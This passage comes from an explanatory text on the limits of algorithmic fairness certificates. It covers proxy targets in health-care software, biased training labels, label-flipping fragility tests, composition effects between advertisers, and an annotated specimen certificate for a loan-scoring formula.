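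A model can also earn a certificate while predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs and did not use race, so it would get a perfect certificate under a metric that lets only race vary. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A fairness verifier would miss this error because it compares a model's outputs with each other, not with patients' needs. To find it, an auditor has to compare the scores with a direct measure of need, such as the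 number of active conditions, separately for each group.

Even with the right target, the training labels may be biased. Suppose loan officers recorded tenants as defaulters after one missed payment but gave homeowners three months to catch up. A model trained on these records will underrate tenants. If the metric counts housing as a relevant difference, this bias does not affect the certificate.

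*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) presents a check of how much a person's result depends on a few training labels. The program ranks the training records by their likely influence on that person's prediction, changes the labels of some of the highest-ranked ones, and retrains the network. On the German Credit dataset, changing a single label reversed the prediction for 38 of 182 people. On four larger datasets, changing at most 0.1% of the labels reversed it for 9% to 22% of the people tested.

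These are probably underestimates for the larger datasets, because the program could not try every combination of labels. But a reversal shows only that the prediction is fragile. To establish bias, someone still has to find out how the original staff assigned those labels. If the bank then corrects the labels and retrains, it has a new model and needs a new certificate.

A certificate can also miss large differences in how the model treats people who are dissimilar under the metric. Suppose the metric never treats a salaried and a self-employed applicant as similar. Employment type has no intermediate values, so no chain of small steps connects the two, and an ε-δ certificate puts no limit on the difference between their scores. The model could give salaried applicants an average score of 0.7 and self-employed applicants 0.3, although 80% of the first group and 78% of the second repay. Comparing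 the gap in scores with the gap in repayment would reveal the problem. Eva proposes this comparison for protected groups, but the auditor also has to make it for ordinary categories such as employment type.

Finally, a decision may depend on several systems. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that components can each be fair for their own task but unfair in combination. For example, an employer and a shop that sells baby goods might compete for advertising space on a web page. The employer bids the same amount to reach two equally qualified people, one of whom has a new baby. The shop outbids the employer for the parent and bids nothing for the other person, which is reasonable for its purpose. The parent never sees the job advertisement, although both advertisers could have valid certificates. An auditor would have to measure who sees the job advertisement and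 apply the employer's similarity metric to that result.

### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the original loan score, which explicitly adds 0.1 for group 1. Its approval rates are based on evenly spread incomes and savings, and the auditor's June test is invented. The statements in the left-hand column could all be true, but a regulator should still reject the model.

| Entry in the certificate | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
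|---|---|---|
| Model: score = 0.6 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.1 × group, version 1 | The proof concerns this formula, and anyone can check it. | Version 2 is fair, or the bank uses version 1. |
| Output: the score, before the cut-off at 0.5 | The guarantee applies to scores. | Similar people get the same decision. Two applicants with income 0.6 and savings 0.4 can score 0.48 and 0.58. |
| Similar people: incomes within 0.02, savings within 0.05, any group | The proof includes pairs from different groups. | These limits are morally right, or income is free of past discrimination. |
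| Tolerance: δ = 0.13 | No two similar people's scores differ by more than 0.13. | Group has no effect. With equal incomes and savings, it still changes the score by 0.10. |
| Scope: every pair with incomes and savings from 0 to 1 | The guarantee covers future applicants as well as past ones. | It covers blank fields, joint applications or incomes above the top of the scale. |
| Verifier: exact calculation, maximum gap 0.127 | The proof is sound, and the margin of 0.003 is ample for ordinary rounding. | The model would pass with δ = 0.12. It would fail. |
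| Deployment: an auditor recomputed 299 random scores from June, and all matched | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of June's scores came from another formula. | The bank used the same formula in July, or staff followed the scores. |
| Approval rates: 42% in group 0, 58% in group 1 | The ratio is 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold. | The rates alone explain the difference. The formula is needed for that. |
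| Accuracy, target and training labels: not assessed | An auditor still has to check all three. | A high score means that a person is likely to repay. |
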